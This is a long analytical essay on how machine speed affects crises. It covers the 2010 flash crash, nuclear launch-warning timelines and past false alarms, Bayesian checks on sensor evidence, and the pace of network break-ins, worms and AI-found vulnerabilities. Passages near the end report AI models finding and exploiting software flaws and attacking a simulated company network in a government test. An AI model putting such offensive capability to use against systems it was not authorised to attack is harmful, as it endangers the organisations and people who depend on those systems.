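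A mistaken shot need not start a war if the other side holds its fire. But the navy under attack has a true warning, because a real missile is coming towards it, and checking the radar again won't show that the launch was a mistake. Somebody has to ask the side that fired or work out its intentions, and a minute is hardly enough for either.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of fast automated systems making things worse for each other is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their main findings almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues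 quote these findings and analyse trading in the futures contract where the crash began.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts (bets on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade extremely fast and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. But they and the slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Their trades with one another added to the volume, which allowed the algorithm to sell faster while the price was falling.

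By 2:45:28 less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and soon began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

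Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, so the crash did not require their programs to malfunction or behave unusually. Deception may have contributed, since American prosecutors in 2015 accused a London trader of placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the crash to warn of a "flash war", in which automated defences respond to each other's attacks too quickly for people to step in. The overview adds that the market soon recovered, whereas a war could do catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the warning, describing a similar event with missiles instead of stocks.

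The comparison holds up best on testing. A trading firm can test its own program thoroughly and still not know how it will behave alongside other firms' programs. Rival armed forces are worse off because they keep their systems secret from each other and can't rehearse together. Investigators of the crash also had a record of every trade, which nobody would have in the middle of a battle.

But a war has no exchange that can halt both sides for five seconds. Physical limits also slow a war much more than a market. A computer can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times at little cost, while a missile takes time to arrive and a ship that has fired all its missiles has to go and get more. Armed forces also affect each other only through what their sensors detect and what their weapons hit, whereas traders all meet in one market. Automated fighting might therefore die down quite soon,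 though it could do a great deal of damage first if the ships were already within range of each other. The crash is good evidence that fast systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it doesn't show how often this would happen between armed forces.

### Whether speed leads to escalation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation is an act nobody intended, such as a launch caused by a malfunction. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that crosses a line the state didn't know its adversary had drawn. They argue that having to fight at machine speed makes both kinds more likely, and that automation bias adds to the risk.

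Speed can also frighten a state that isn't under attack yet. NTI's *Risky Business* cites Michael Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. A leader who expects to lose in two days has less reason to wait than one who expects to hold out for months.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, drew on the Cold War to make a similar argument about instability, when most writing on autonomous weapons dealt with law, ethics and engineering. In a wargame run by RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which is some evidence for this argument. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly an adversary's attempts to de-escalate. The wargame shows that experienced people can escalate inadvertently, but not how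 likely this is outside the game.

The historical record is more reassuring. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and write that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. They also cite a 1995 article in which Dan Reiter argued that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Most governments that feared an attack evidently waited, which is the better choice under Schelling's formula when P is low.

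No proxy war between the superpowers' allies turned into a war between the superpowers themselves. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to decisions that could take hours, along with direct communication and an understanding of each other's nuclear limits. Patrons also had some room to hold back the allies they armed. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to reduce that room and shorten the time for decisions, although they allow that it might also help manage crises. They estimate the direction of these changes but not their size. If they are right, the past lack of escalation is weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis where both sides have one minute to decide.

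Faster decisions can also favour the defender. Automatic fire helps a ship stop incoming missiles, and a short-range gun like Phalanx can do little to an opponent that isn't attacking. If both navies in the strait automated only this kind of defence, surprise attacks would be less likely to succeed and mistakes would be less likely to start a war. The argument doesn't extend to missiles fired at the enemy's launchers, because the enemy would see them as an attack.

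Machines can also be more restrained than people. A program doesn't get nervous when it meets a burglar, and its designers can forbid it to fire first or to fire beyond a certain line. Horowitz and colleagues think automation, used well, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis by processing information and passing on orders faster. But they warn that systems built on fixed rules often do badly in unfamiliar situations. A machine's restraint therefore depends on how well its designers predicted the crisis.

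States have their own reasons to keep control, since no leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues doubted in 2019 that cautious government bureaucracies would be early users of machine learning for nuclear operations. Several nations have since given assurances that they will not delegate nuclear launches to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that some nuclear powers would not keep to such a limit, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It grants that AI might decide more rationally than people, but cites the argument that an AI that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

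Handing control to a machine can even be an advantage in bargaining, because an opponent can't hope that the machine will back down out of fear. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. A leader who uses delegation as a threat may be reluctant to take back control, even when delegation makes an accident more likely.

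Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to become less common as people gain experience with AI. He argues that the effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning forces that can retaliate after a nuclear attack. This fits Schelling's formula, because an attacker that can't destroy the other side's forces gains little from surprise, however fast it decides. A state that doubts its forces would survive has more to lose by being slow, so it is more likely to delegate, and its neighbours have more reason to worry about its false alarms.

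## Nuclear warning, where leaders have minutes

A government can wait before retaliating if its nuclear forces would survive an attack. American submarines at sea would very probably survive, because nobody can reliably find them, and bombers can escape by taking off. But the land-based missiles are in silos at known locations. If Russia attacked the silos, the president would have to fire the missiles before the Russian warheads landed or risk losing most of them. Strategists call firing before impact "launch on warning" or "launch under attack."

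### From launch to decision

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out what Americans would do in that time:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Staff contact the president and whichever advisers they can reach |
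| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the attack and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends it |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

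The president therefore gets a briefing of about a minute and then about seven minutes to decide. Radars may confirm the attack as those seven minutes begin, or when only two are left. Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general, as saying the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

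A submarine can fire from much closer, and a missile that took ten minutes to arrive would land as the briefing ended. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) records that a West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

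### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system after several such alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counts 78 conference calls that duty officers held in 1979 about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms between January 1979 and June 1980 went to the next level, which brings in senior officers. No alarm had ever reached the last level, which brings in the president.

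On 9 November 1979, data simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. The displays showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from satellites and radars. Within a minute they saw that these sensors showed no attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that it took less than six minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm was false. His memorandum is attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

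Brown found the episode mostly reassuring. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). He had some reason to worry, since Soviet officers might have mistaken American aircraft responding to a false alarm for the start of a real attack.

During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, a duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

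The cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command centres by sending a message that reported zero attacking missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received data by a different route and showed nothing unusual. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the centres decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors reported no missiles, the numbers made no sense and the centres' screens showed different things.

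During the June 1980 false alarm, the Pentagon took 32 minutes from the first false reading to close the incident, longer than a Russian missile needs to arrive. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from declassified documents, but Podvig can't explain why the duty officer called in senior officers nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. That call caused a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. The error returned, and Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again.

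Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people had worked properly even though the electronics had not, and that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. Both conclusions seem right. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and nobody moved towards firing a missile. But the officers kept following procedures written for a real attack even though they already believed there wasn't one.

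### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He could not be certain until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed.

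Petrov made a good decision under great stress, but the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated, because several levels of command stood between him and any decision to launch. Moscow's standard procedure was also to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching, as Podvig explains in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020).

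Twelve years later, on 25 January 1995, a Russian radar crew detected what looked like a single four-stage missile off northern Norway. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles helped less here, because Russian planners had considered that an attack might begin with one missile exploding high above the ground to blind their radars. The object was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew didn't know, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

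President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase the day after, and he told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger three out of ten. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the story was meant to remind the world of Russia's nuclear weapons, because the war in Chechnya had made the country look weak.

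### What a second sensor is worth

In each case, other evidence contradicted the alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much such evidence should reduce confidence in the alarm. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is one in 10,000. Over 10,000 years, the system would give about 10,000 false alarms and one real one. The odds that any single alarm signals a real attack are therefore about 1 to 10,000.

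A second sensor, which works independently and errs 1% of the time, then looks for the same missiles. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading in an attack / chance of this reading in a false alarm)

The sensor would confirm 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 99.

| Evidence | Odds of a real attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
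| Alarm, and second sensor sees nothing | about 1 to 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Alarm, and second sensor confirms | about 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Alarm, and two more sensors confirm | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Alarm, and three more sensors confirm | about 97 to 1 | 99% |

In Blair's timeline, the satellite gives the alarm and the radars check it a few minutes later. A president who waits for the radars will usually learn that nothing is there. But even if the radars also report an attack, a president who launched on these odds would start a nuclear war by mistake 99 times out of 100. The next independent evidence might well be the explosions, which would come too late to save the silos.

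The result depends heavily on the starting odds. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack in the next month is 1%, and false alarms still occur once a year. A single alarm then gives odds of about 1 to 8, and a confirmation raises them to about 12 to 1, or 92%. The same two readings that meant little in a quiet year now look close to proof, but 1 in 13 launches based on them would still be a mistake.

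The second sensor must also be independent. On 6 June 1980, screens at three command centres showed incoming missiles, but all three took their numbers from the same faulty equipment, so the second and third screens added almost no evidence of an attack. Anyone who had counted them as separate confirmations would have raised the odds of an attack from 1:10,000 to roughly even.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) consider a mistaken mass launch extremely unlikely, because every past false warning ended before a president had to decide and because the people assessing an attack would take the international situation into account. They worry more about a hasty decision during a real war. The crisis example supports this concern, since the evidence in it looks convincing and fear is high.

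They still want to keep the option of launching quickly, because an attacker who knows that the silos may be empty when its warheads land has less reason to attack them. But they also write that Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy a large part of the American force unless it became far better at finding submarines. If so, the attacker already faces terrible retaliation, and launch on warning adds rather little to deterrence. In peacetime, given the odds above, a president would do better to wait for the explosions.

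### Perimeter and the option to wait

Waiting is harder for leaders who expect the first missiles to kill them. Soviet leaders feared an American strike on themselves and their communications, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which Westerners often call the "dead hand". Under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in silos.

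According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two men with knowledge of Perimeter told Wired that the system was meant to stop an overeager Soviet leader from launching too soon. A leader who trusted it could hold off on launching when an alarm was doubtful, because the Soviet Union would retaliate even if the alarm proved real and he died. It could calm him even if the Americans had never heard of it.

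This is a sensible answer to the problem of haste, but some of the danger remains, because the officers in the bunker would have to decide when they knew least, with nobody to ask. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, who compiled the timeline above, was uneasy when he learned that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people and so much automation. The account of Perimeter's purpose also comes from insiders' later recollections, and there is little record of what Soviet leaders thought of it.

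Russia may still have Perimeter. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates an Interfax headline that the system has been modernised. In the same report, Viktor Yesin, a retired commander, said Russia would have to plan for a pre-emptive strike if the United States put missiles in Europe. He evidently still feared an attack that arrives too fast, even with Perimeter.

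### How AI could lengthen or shorten the window

AI could save a little time after a launch. In Blair's timeline, crews spend about three minutes judging the satellite's data, and the Pentagon needs another two or three to prepare and send an order. If software saved three minutes in all, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. The extra time would be useful, but software can't bring the missiles into the radars' view or make advisers available any sooner.

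AI could gain leaders much more time before a launch than after one. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of the signs that an adversary is preparing to act, which would let a government consult its advisers and allies earlier. Software that compares satellite images every day might notice missiles leaving their bases hours or days ahead. But an exercise can look much like preparation for war, and a government that wrongly expects an attack may strike first out of the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

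Machine learning is also hard to apply to nuclear warning, because no country has recorded a nuclear missile attack that a model could learn from. Developers would have to train models on test launches and simulations. Horowitz and colleagues added in 2019 that an adversary may be able to feed a neural network false data that it misidentifies with high confidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still lack real attacks to train on.

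AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide by making nuclear forces easier to find. Mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because an attacker can't track them long enough to hit them. Horowitz and colleagues think that machine learning could help find them by searching large amounts of sensor data, and that uncrewed vessels might follow submarines. A state that feared losing its missiles would have reason to fire them at the first warning of an attack.

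A disarming strike would still be extremely hard. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. Ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about one in 38,000. If the chance of destroying each were 99%, one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 37%. The attacker would also have to keep track of every launcher until its weapons arrived.

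But a leader under threat may act on much less than this. Chambers and colleagues openly discuss how the United States might attack North Korea's nuclear forces in a growing conflict, and note that American leaders might see a brief chance to strike before the launchers leave their bases. North Korea's leaders can read this too, which gives them strong reason to move the launchers or fire early. Better tracking would increase that pressure even if it could never find every launcher.

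The possible harm looks larger than the possible benefit, though neither has been measured. Faster assessment gives a president a few more minutes, but a leader who fears losing everything may feel unable to wait at all. Countries with well-hidden submarines can use better warning and largely ignore the threat to their other forces, while countries that rely on a few dozen mobile launchers have much more to fear from better tracking.

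### Promises of human control

Most official promises concern the final decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. A US law of December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. None of the three provides for inspection, which would be difficult because states keep the software highly secret.

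In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The president can ask for advice, but military advisers must pass on and carry out the order. In Russia, the decision formally belongs to the highest political and military leadership, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019). Perimeter, if it still works as its designers intended, would leave the decision to a bunker crew. A human would still be in control, so a promise of human control doesn't determine who decides or what that person knows.

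American plans put AI in the steps before the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. Podvig sees the difficulty in those earlier steps, because leaders already base their decisions on information that computers have processed. In June 1980, officers took a screen of random numbers seriously even though their own sensors showed nothing. A polished assessment written by AI would be harder to dismiss, and calling NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

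After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The same comparison would catch some mistakes by an AI system, but only if the officers can still see the sensor data and have time to read them.

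## Speed in attacks on computer networks

The people who defend company networks judge alarms every day, and some of their deadlines are shorter than the seven minutes a president might have to judge a nuclear alarm. In the fastest break-in that the security company CrowdStrike has recorded, the intruder got beyond the first computer in 27 seconds.

### How long each stage takes

An attack often begins with a flaw in a piece of software. Attackers write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to get in), while the software's maker writes a patch for customers to install. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers began using a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure.

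Once inside a network, an intruder tries to reach other computers or gain administrator privileges. CrowdStrike calls the time this takes "breakout time." Criminal groups divide the work. One group breaks in and hands the access to another, which might then encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom.

| Interval in 2025 | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patch release to exploitation | Mean of −7 days | Kutscher |
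| Entry to hand-off to a second group | Median of 22 seconds (over 8 hours in 2022) | Kutscher |
| Entry to breakout, for criminals | Average of 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to detection | Median of 14 days (11 in 2024) | Kutscher |
| Entry to detection, for espionage | Median of 122 days | Kutscher |

Installing a patch can take weeks. After the Code Red worm spread in 2001, it took 16 days to patch most of the affected computers, and thousands were still unpatched six weeks later.

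CrowdStrike and Mandiant both profit from worry about fast attacks. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and stops intruders, and its announcement of the 29-minute figure ends with an offer of a free trial. Kutscher runs the consulting business of Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that companies hire after a break-in. The figures in Mandiant (2026) come from the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, which may not be typical of all attacks.

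Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, though the ratio is rough because the two figures cover different sets of break-ins. A defender who cut detection time from 14 days to seven would still be far too late to prevent a typical breakout. The same improvement would help against a spy who steals documents for months, because each day of earlier detection prevents a day of theft.

### A race between breakout and containment

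Let B be the intruder's breakout time, D the time the defender takes to detect the break-in, and C the time to contain it, for example by disconnecting the computer and locking the stolen accounts. The defender keeps the intruder on the first computer if

D + C < B

If every breakout took 29 minutes and containment took 30, the defender would be too late even with instant detection. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* makes this point against companies that sell faster detection.

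Real breakout times vary, so faster detection can still win some races. CrowdStrike's announcement gives only the average and the fastest. If breakout times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short times and a few long ones, the defender's chance of winning is

P = exp(−(D + C)/29)

with both times in minutes:

| Time to contain | Detection in 20 minutes | Detection in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
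| 1 minute | 48% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 18% | 34% |
| 2 hours | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 day | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Faster detection is worth 45 percentage points to a company that can contain an intruder in a minute, but nothing to one that needs a day. Only the sum of detection time (D) and containment time (C) matters, so saving a minute on containment helps as much as saving one on detection, and may be much cheaper. MalwareTech writes that in many organisations the security team can't disconnect anything itself. It raises an incident and other departments discuss the response, a process that can take days.

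The model treats breakout as the end of the contest, which is too strict. An intruder who has reached a second computer still needs time to find the valuable data or encrypt the network, so late containment can limit the damage.

### Worms

Attacks ran at machine speed long before AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. The Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, and in its early stage the number doubled every 37 minutes. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*).

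*Inside the Slammer Worm* explains why Slammer spread faster than Code Red. Code Red had to wait for each computer it contacted to answer. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. After about three minutes, the worm was trying more than 55 million addresses a second. It carried no destructive instructions, but the traffic alone cut off cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

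The standard model of an epidemic describes the early spread well. If i is the infected share of the vulnerable computers and β is the rate at which each infected one finds others, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

At the Slammer worm's rate of spread, one infected computer among 75,000 vulnerable ones becomes about 130 after one minute and about 14,000 after two. Many network operators reacted quickly and began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every computer it could.

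In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly networks would have to react to contain a worm. If every network began blocking Code Red's traffic within two hours, the worm would reach less than 1% of vulnerable computers in a day. To get the same result against a worm that searched for targets 100 times as fast, networks would have to react within two minutes. Both figures assume that the defence covers every path between networks. When only the 100 largest internet providers took part, they blocked 99.7% of those paths. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable computers through the remaining 0.3%, even when the providers reacted in under a second.

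WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, began to spread on 12 May 2017. *WannaCry update*, by the antivirus company Avast, reports about 10,000 detections an hour. After a little over seven hours, Marcus Hutchins, who publishes as MalwareTech, registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. Each new copy of the worm checked that address and stopped if it got an answer. *WannaCry* (2017), by his employer Kryptos Logic, estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand computers by then and that the address prevented 14 to 16 million further infections, many of them repeats on the same machines. One person's decision therefore stopped an attack that spread at machine speed, but only because the worm's creators had left a way to switch it off.

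Patches for the flaws that Slammer and WannaCry exploited existed before the attacks, and WannaCry's was two months old. Organisations that had installed the relevant patch did not need to react in minutes. Some had not installed WannaCry's patch because they ran around the clock or feared that it would break their other software, according to *WannaCry ransomware attack*.

### What AI has added

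AI has so far had its clearest effect on finding software flaws. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, collects the AI laboratories' own reports. Google's Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in widely used database software in 2024. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Claude models had identified more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. It later reported that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human help.

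Software makers can use such models to find flaws first, but this gives their customers far more patches to install. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and 570 in July 2026, a record at the time according to The CyberWire. The Stack reported a later update with nearly 1,000, and the October 2026 update had about 1,400. At ten minutes per flaw, one person would need 28 hours to decide what to do about 170 flaws and nearly six working weeks for 1,400, so the next update would arrive before they had finished. Few organisations need every fix, but each has to work out which ones it needs.

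Attackers use AI too, though accounts differ on how much. CrowdStrike says that groups using AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025. That figure covers everything those groups did, including attacks in which AI may have played a small part. Kutscher describes malicious programs that query language models while they run, but he does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and he attributes most successful break-ins to human and systemic failures. His view carries some weight because his company sells AI-powered defence and would gain if AI attacks seemed more serious. In November 2026, however, Google reported that attackers were "moving beyond basic prompting". Some now use AI agents to work out which flaws newly released patches fix, so a patch can help them attack anyone who has not installed it.

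### Is "machine speed" a sales claim?

MalwareTech argues that vendors present automated attacks as new to sell AI defences, although worms have spread automatically since 1988. Breakout times were already falling in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Language models are also slow compared with ordinary code, and many attackers don't need them because they already succeed so often.

He would rather make speed matter less, using measures that don't require a language model. Windows can keep stored passwords where an intruder can't copy them, and can give each computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to the others. Most office computers never need to connect to each other, so a firewall can block those connections. If an intruder gets past these defenses, ordinary security software can disconnect a computer as soon as it detects password theft.

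The figures mostly support his claim about the past. Hand-off time fell from eight hours to 22 seconds, a far larger drop than the one in breakout time. Kutscher's explanation, which does not involve AI, is that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. CrowdStrike's announcement says breakout became 65% faster in 2025, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. The company credits AI, but it gives examples of attackers using AI rather than comparing breakout times with and without it.

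The race model also supports his remedy. Automatic disconnection reduces C to seconds. Blocking connections between computers lengthens B against every attacker, perhaps indefinitely. But the blocking has to be nearly complete, as the simulation with 0.3% of paths left open showed, and a large company can take a long time to find every forgotten connection.

His argument is weaker for machines that can't run the security software, because an automatic rule can't disconnect a machine that raises no alert. Kutscher reports that spies increasingly break into routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, and this equipment typically can't run the software. One tool used in such break-ins stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

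He also cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attack a simulated, undefended company network. The model took over the network in only three of ten attempts, which he takes as a sign that AI attackers are overrated. But an attacker can try more than once. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time, though on a defended network each failure might raise an alarm. The success rate was also still rising when the model reached its budget for each attempt, and Anthropic has since released stronger versions. His claim that few attackers use AI may therefore soon be out of date. His advice may still hold, because an AI can't use a stolen password that gives no access either.

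The Cipher Brief article takes the opposite view, that having a person review each fix can delay it long enough for attackers to strike first. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, which measures the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed use. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Mandiant's figure for 2025 was already negative, so the two evidently count different flaws or measure from different points. By either measure, reviewing the fix seems seldom to be the main delay. If attackers need a day, a one-hour review uses 4% of it, and if they start a week before the patch exists, skipping the review can't get the fix out before they start. Review time would matter much more if the average fell to an hour, which the tracker projected for late 2026.

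### When the defence does the damage

Automatic disconnection will sometimes hit an innocent machine. It is still worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the alert is genuine, L is the loss that disconnection would prevent, and c is the cost of disconnecting a machine by mistake. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $1 million. If a mistake leaves one employee idle for a few hours, at a cost of $200, disconnecting pays even when only one alert in 5,000 is genuine. If the machine is a hospital's records server and a mistake costs $100,000, at least one alert in 11 has to be genuine. MalwareTech's rule of disconnecting first and asking later therefore suits laptops much better than servers. An attacker who learned the rule might even set off false alerts to shut a server down.

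Blocking traffic has the same problem on a larger scale. Operators could safely block the Slammer worm because it used a channel that carried little else. The researchers who studied it warned that if it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did.

A hurried or automatic update can also break many machines at once. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 a defect in a single CrowdStrike update for Windows computers, rather than an attack, disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Security software needs deep access to a computer, so a mistake in it can stop the whole machine.

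Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on how soon an attack is likely. Suppose three days of testing would cut the chance that the patch causes an outage from 5% to 1%, and that an outage costs $1 million and a break-in $10 million. Testing saves an average of $40,000 in outage costs, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in is below about one in 750 a day. Once attackers are known to be using the flaw, the company should probably install the patch at once.

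But a company that makes this choice for 50 patches has a 92% chance of at least one outage, compared with 39% if it tests them all. The numbers are invented, but they show how many quick decisions, each sensible on its own, can together make an outage likely.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had failures within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list them with the causes given at the time:

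| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | A Federal Aviation Administration network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
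| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The link between hurried patching and network outages is best established for the NSA. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, and the authorities called for urgent updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" after this patching, including at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account, and said that its critical capabilities kept working. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be fixed by 20 November.

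The evidence is thinner for the other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused the outages. The report relies on three unnamed people. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, describes growing agreement among officials and politicians, who had published no technical findings.

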